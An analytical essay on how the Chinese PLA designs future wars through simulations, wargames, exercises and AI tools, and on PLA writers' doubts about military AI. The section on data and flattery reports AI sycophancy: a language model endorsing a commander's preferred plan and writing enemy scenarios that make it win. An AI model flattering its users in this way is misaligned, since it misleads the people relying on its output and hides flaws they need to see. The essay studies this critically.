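A simulation can only work out the consequences of what its makers put into it, as with the jammers in the island example. Running it a thousand times will make the result look more certain but no more accurate. Kania raises this worry at the end of her 2019 article, asking whether the PLA might overestimate how far lessons from games apply to real war and so misjudge the military balance. The PLA has not fought a war recently, so it has few other ways to check.

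*The wargaming signalling paradox* (Ruzic, 2026) describes a simulation from outside the PLA, published in June 2025 by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, in which 27 drones had a better than 90% chance of destroying rocket artillery protected by air defences. According to Ruzic, the defenders followed fixed responses and never learned from the swarm's behaviour, and a drone that entered the jamming zone had a 20% chance of being destroyed. If all 27 drones entered the zone, about 22 would survive it on average. If the chance of being destroyed were 60%, only about 11 would. The 90% result therefore depends heavily on a number the researchers chose, and they cannot check that number by running the simulation more often.

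Ruzic, who works for the arms company BAE Systems, draws much larger conclusions than this example supports. Ruzic suggests that the university's findings are reaching military planners, but bases this on the university's close ties to the defence sector. The article places China's October 2025 planning document seven years after Russia's failure in Ukraine, although Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. It also portrays Chinese wargaming as ignoring political will and influence. Kania and McCaslin report that the PLA has experimented with political warfare in its games, though it may not model politics well.

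Ruzic's article draws its most telling evidence from Ryan Martinson's study of the Chinese navy's Blue Team Centre, whose staff play foreign navies in wargames. In 2017 the centre criticized its own research as "not deep, not thorough, and not professional". Its staff sometimes viewed the enemy from a Chinese perspective and played it using PLA methods and command systems, which turned games into "Red vs. Red". Martinson noted that other countries have the same problem and that the centre may since have dealt with it. The fault is still serious for a war designer, because a force that has learned to beat a copy of itself may be badly prepared for a different opponent.

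The usual reply is that games cost little and that exercises will reveal their mistakes. In late 2025 China's state broadcaster praised wargames as a low-cost, repeatable way for commanders to learn war without fighting. Low cost does make games useful for rejecting bad plans. If the boats cannot carry enough food for the garrison even under rules that favour them, the designers can drop the plan before anyone builds a boat. A win is much weaker evidence that a plan is good, since the rules alone may explain it.

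Designers could strengthen the test by playing the same plan under rival sets of rules, including some that their superiors think are wrong. The broadcaster says the PLA currently follows a principle of "one war, one game", under which designers write detailed rules for each war within common standards. This should make the games more realistic if the forecast of that war is good, but a bad forecast will shape both the plan and the game that is supposed to test it.

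Exercises are a real check on a design because soldiers and terrain do not follow a programmer's rules. In Hu Jian's brigade exercise, the blue force kept fighting in a way the theory of key points had not predicted. The PLA has invested in such blue forces. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army assessment, describes a growing set of training centres with dedicated opposing forces, the largest at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia. In 2021, Kania and McCaslin found the blue forces varied and increasingly professional but fragmented, with weak coordination and weak common standards.

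But an exercise can test only the forces an army already has. It can show how long a brigade takes to cross a river, or whether its units can work without a command post, but not how 1,200 unbuilt boats would fare against drones the enemy has not yet bought. Umpires also still have to decide who would have died. Exercises are therefore a good check on plans that use today's army but a weak one on designs for a war fifteen years away, when designers have the most freedom and the least evidence to work from.

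## Generative AI, procurement and doubts since 2022

By 2024, researchers at the National Defense University wanted to turn the invention of new ways to fight into a branch of engineering. Ge, Jia and Ming (2024), in *Research on operational concept development framework*, argue that the form of war is changing too fast for officers to develop operational concepts by writing alone. They propose a framework with four layers and six segments, intended to let a team describe, design and verify a concept. They also draw on the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's idea of a "hall for workshop of metasynthetic engineering", which would combine experts, data and computer models to work on one complex problem.

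### Concepts a computer can run

In *面向任务驱动的作战概念推演系统设计与实现* ("Design and implementation of a task-driven system for playing through operational concepts"), Guan, Gong and colleagues (2024) at the National University of Defense Technology describe software they built to break a concept into tasks and record four kinds of relationship between them. An essay can propose that small boats supply the invented island garrison without specifying who loads the boats, what has to happen first, or where the boats go if the enemy closes a beach, but a computer needs those details. In the island example, loading is part of supplying (hierarchy) and comes before sailing (time), the boats use either the north beach or the south one (selection), and they cannot leave until a scout reports (dependency). A trial using a long-range attack showed that the software could represent such an attack, not that the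 attack would succeed.

Other researchers worked on how to determine the forces a concept requires. An, Si and colleagues (2024), in *面向作战概念开发的能力需求分析指标体系构建* ("Building an indicator system for capability requirements in concept development"), link three networks into a "super network" and use it to derive measures of capability from a concept. A designer who changes the concept can then see which requirements change with it. *Unmanned combat concept based on DoDAF research on systematic description method* (2025) has a similar aim for operations in which uncrewed forces capture and control an objective. It uses DoDAF, the US Defense Department's standard format for describing military systems. Hu Jian had complained in 2019 about borrowed American theories, but borrowing a format is less risky because it does not include ideas about how to fight.

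This work makes a war design easier to criticize, because a reviewer who can see every task and dependency may find the one that cannot work. That is much harder with an essay. But the design still starts from a judgement about the form of war, which is assumed as a premise. The papers are by university researchers, so they are not evidence that a theatre command or a service has used the tools to decide what to buy.

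### The "AI commander"

A simulated campaign also needs a commander. The same three researchers, Jia, Ming and Ge, write in *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (2025) that the virtual commanders in the PLA's joint simulations cannot make intelligent decisions. This makes it hard to test plans without people taking part, and therefore hard to run the hundreds of games that a fair comparison of two plans can require.

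Their answer is a program that imitates how a human commander thinks and behaves in a joint campaign. They based it on the theory of naturalistic decision-making, which describes how experienced people decide under pressure. Such people often recognize a familiar kind of situation and take the first option that seems workable.

The project became widely known in 2024 through the South China Morning Post. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, reported that the program had supreme command in large computer wargames involving all branches of the PLA, and that its makers had confined it to a laboratory in Shijiazhuang. Chen linked the confinement to the rule that only the Central Military Commission can mobilize the army. "Cage" is a dramatic word for confining a program built to command simulated forces. Chen also described the program as learning and growing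 quickly in virtual wars. Jia and colleagues are more modest, offering a definition, a framework and a set of models that they call a feasible solution. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, they wanted to test plans to "weigh the good with the bad".

Chen wrote that the program copies human commanders' flaws as well as their strengths. That is useful when it commands the Chinese side, because a plan should not depend on a brilliant general. But when it plays the enemy, it would probably fight as a Chinese player does, like AlphaWar, so a war designer would need a second program to look for ways to defeat the plan.

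### What PLA Daily's theorists expected in 2023

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization or the military use of AI. Forty dealt with decision-making, 27 with uncrewed weapons, 14 with influencing what people think and feel, and ten with understanding the battlefield. Some authors expected language models such as ChatGPT to write training scenarios.

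Some writers expected AI to take over decision-making in three phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in history. Later, the model would turn the commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. In the last phase, AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. They thought this last phase was likely partly because AI had outscored 90% of candidates in the US bar exam, which they took as a sign that it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. War differs from a bar exam, which has set answers and no enemy trying to change the questions.

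A bolder argument was that AI could predict future wars without learning from human experience of war, just as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself without studying human games. This idea is attractive to an army that last fought a major war in 1979. However, AlphaZero's games against itself were real games of Go because it had the complete rules, and nobody has the complete rules of a war in 2040.

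Many authors in Takagi's sample worried that uncrewed weapons might go out of control or start a war by accident, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that fighting might move faster than political decisions. They pointed out that data from reconnaissance and intercepted messages comes without labels, and that the enemy fakes some of it. They thought ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. The criticism of ChatGPT applied to the models of 2023, but data faked by an enemy remains a problem even for better models.

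Enthusiasts replied to these objections that larger models and more data might produce abilities nobody could predict from current AI. They compared the problems of conventional war to horse manure in London. In the early twentieth century the city had 300,000 horses and no good way to deal with their manure, and then the motor car made the problem irrelevant. The comparison is a fair warning against judging a technology by its first version, but it is a weak reply to specific objections because it could be used equally well against any objection, including a correct one. It also does not help designers decide what to build this year.

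Takagi concludes that the saying about first-class armies designing war sums up the PLA's vision, in which China would create a new kind of warfare and beat the United States under rules of its own making. The saying was durable. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, writes that the PLA aspires to "design" future warfare and cites a January 2016 PLA Daily commentary by Jia Daojin of the Academy of Military Science. The headline included the claim that designing armaments means designing future warfare. Takagi, however, counts the articles on each use of AI but not those that mention designing war, so it is unclear how much of the sample the conclusion represents. Takagi also wrongly writes that the 2017 Party congress did not mention intelligentization. Xi's report had called for it, and the error makes the writing of 2023 look newer than it was.

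Takagi's article includes both a failure and a success in designing a future war around an immature technology. Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist of air power, wrongly expected bombing alone to win wars, while German officers worked out how to use tanks when tanks were still primitive, and defeated France in 1940. Takagi argues that theories fail when they expect one technology to decide a war by itself. The warning is sensible, but a Chinese officer who wanted AI to control every part of a campaign could easily believe he was following it.

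### Hu Xiaofeng on AGI

Hu Xiaofeng, the chief designer of the PLA's wargames, and a colleague from the National Defense University wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025 (Rong and Hu, 2025). They describe AGI as AI on a par with human intelligence and expect it to change ideas about war far more than mechanization or informatization did.

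They ask whether simulations might one day settle a war before it begins, but leave the question open. They are more definite about whether AGI could rebuild the theory of war. They write that it might improve the theory but cannot grasp the practical side of war. If they are right, AI could help a war designer with ideas but could not determine which would work against an enemy. This warning carries more weight than most warnings about simulation because it comes from Hu.

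Rong and Hu also think that better predictions could make war more likely. A leader with precise forecasts may become overconfident and gamble. If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first. They treat this as a danger, whereas Wen Bing had recommended "preemptive action" ten years earlier as a way to seize the initiative.

The article does not seem to have started a debate. Rong and Hu's English translator found no follow-up in 2025 or 2026, when PLA writing on AI turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

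### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement notices are better evidence of what the PLA wants than articles are, because someone has to fund the purchases. *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. A separate CSET study used 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in the same two years. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, sets out the implications for the United States.

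Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, summarizes the case made by Bresnick and his co-authors. They argue that the PLA is developing prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, underwater tracking and decision support, and is further along than most observers assume. They also suggest that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may want decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

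Decision support is the closest of these to designing war, but not very close. A system that recommends which missile to fire at which ship works with existing forces, while a war designer has to choose future ones. A staff could use the same tool for design by running it on imaginary forces, but a purchase is not evidence that anyone has.

A procurement request shows that a unit wanted something and expected to pay for it, while a contract award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Neither shows that the system worked or that officers used it. The evidence on generative AI has similar limits. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by Recorded Future, a company that sells security intelligence, concludes that the PLA has "likely" procured generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted foreign and Chinese language models for it. Such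 tools could help forecasters read about other armies, which is a useful but small part of designing a war.

### Data, flattery and false reports

Chinese specialists had doubts about military AI before ChatGPT became popular. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which specialists worried about data, testing and whether commanders could trust the results. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, suggests that the shortage of data continued. It analysed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with links to the PLA. Researchers complained of too little real data on air combat and underwater conditions. Some proposed to fill the gap with computer-generated synthetic data, but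 an AI trained on data from a simulation will also learn the simulation's assumptions.

Xiong and Li (2025), in *Digital twin battlefield*, complain that existing combat simulations are slow to assess a changing situation and rely on fixed physical models. They propose a "digital twin", a model that updates itself with data from the real battlefield. This should help a commander during a war, but it is of little use for designing a war fifteen years ahead, because there is no battlefield yet to provide the data.

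Generative AI models can tell users what they want to hear, a problem that the older wargame programs did not have. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, June 2026) described a PLA Daily article that attributed this to the way developers train the models and to human feedback. The article listed operational wargaming among the areas at risk, along with command and intelligence, because a flattering model can endorse a choice its user has already made and ignore the alternatives.

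Suppose the general in charge of the island supply plan prefers the large ship with its jammers. A staff officer mentions this when asking a language model to write enemy scenarios, and the model produces enemies whose drones depend on radio links, so the ship wins every game. Unlike the casualty figures in Hu's older games, a scenario in fluent prose contains no calculation for the officer to check. The staff could test for this bias by making the same request twice, the second time saying that the general prefers the boats. If the enemy's drones change too, the staff should throw out both sets of scenarios.

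Officers' false reports can also mislead an AI that learns from them. Xi's purges have made officers afraid, so they have a reason to report good results whatever happened. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and found none that made this point, though about 340 linked AI to training data or data quality. The Chinese phrase for fabricating data appeared six times in the whole of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The leadership knows about the false reports, since the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 that warned against "fabricated training results".

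Exercises can correct a wargame only if units report the results honestly. Even one false number can hide a fatal flaw in a war design. Suppose the forty supply boats share ten loading berths. If each boat takes an hour to load, the whole fleet is ready in four hours. If each takes three hours, the last boats are ready after twelve, when the night is probably over. If a unit measured three hours but reported one, the plan would look sound in every game the staff played, however good the AI was.

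### Ukraine as a test

The war in Ukraine lets Chinese war designers study a long conflict in which both sides use large numbers of drones, something China has not experienced itself. The RAND team notes that the PLA has followed the war closely. Much of the Chinese research the team reviewed is about drone swarms that share information and divide up tasks. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have tested a system in which one operator controls more than 200 drones. However, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues point out that people still fly most drones in Ukraine by hand, and that the drones do not coordinate with one another.

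A designer could draw opposite conclusions from this. Coordinated swarms may be harder to use in combat than Chinese theorists expected, in which case jamming the link to the operator will remain valuable. Or Russia and Ukraine may be fighting an early version of intelligentized war, in which case the first army to field real swarms will have a large advantage. Someone who already believes in intelligentized war will find the second explanation natural, and nothing in the fighting so far rules it out. Designers can therefore still interpret a foreign war to fit their assumptions, but it gives them real figures for losses, jamming and production that they could use in their games.

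### Overconfidence or accepted risk?

Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers of AI, including the danger of expecting too much of it, and is going ahead anyway. There is plenty of evidence that it knows the dangers. Writers in the military press have described biased data, deception, loss of control and models that flatter their users, often in detail. Lim counted 153 PLA Daily articles in 2025 that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander, up from 45 in 2018. These articles increased only slightly faster than all articles on AI and command, which roughly tripled over the same period.

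The writers who warn about AI may not be the ones who promise victory through it, and neither group necessarily decides what to buy. An army accepts a risk when somebody with authority considers it and goes ahead anyway. A newspaper printing a warning one day and a prediction of AI-controlled war the next does not show that this has happened. Better evidence would be a project that the PLA delayed because of a failed test, or a contract that required an independent team to try to fool the system.

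The warnings also vary between sources. The RAND team found little discussion of escalation or uncontrolled AI in the publications they reviewed, while Takagi found both in PLA Daily in 2023, and Rong and Hu wrote about both in 2025. The kind of publication may explain the difference, since an engineer writing about how drones keep formation has little reason to discuss how wars start. If so, the people building the systems may be reading and writing less about the gravest risks than the theorists.

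China's leaders have a plausible reason to accept the risks knowingly. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. If the leaders believe that many officers fit this description, AI could be an improvement without being very good. But those same officers would have to supply its data and notice its mistakes. In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report retold by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). The same report described an article in *China Military Science* by the major general who heads the Army Engineering University. He wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, which goes well beyond the assistant's role that PLA Daily usually gives it.

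Chinese military authors seem realistic about the faults of current AI but much less careful in forecasting how AI will change war. Many treat the arrival of a new form of war as settled and discuss only how to get there safely. The most important question for someone using AI is whether the system works, but a war designer also has to ask whether the expected war will come at all. The warnings about data, flattery and control do not address that second question.
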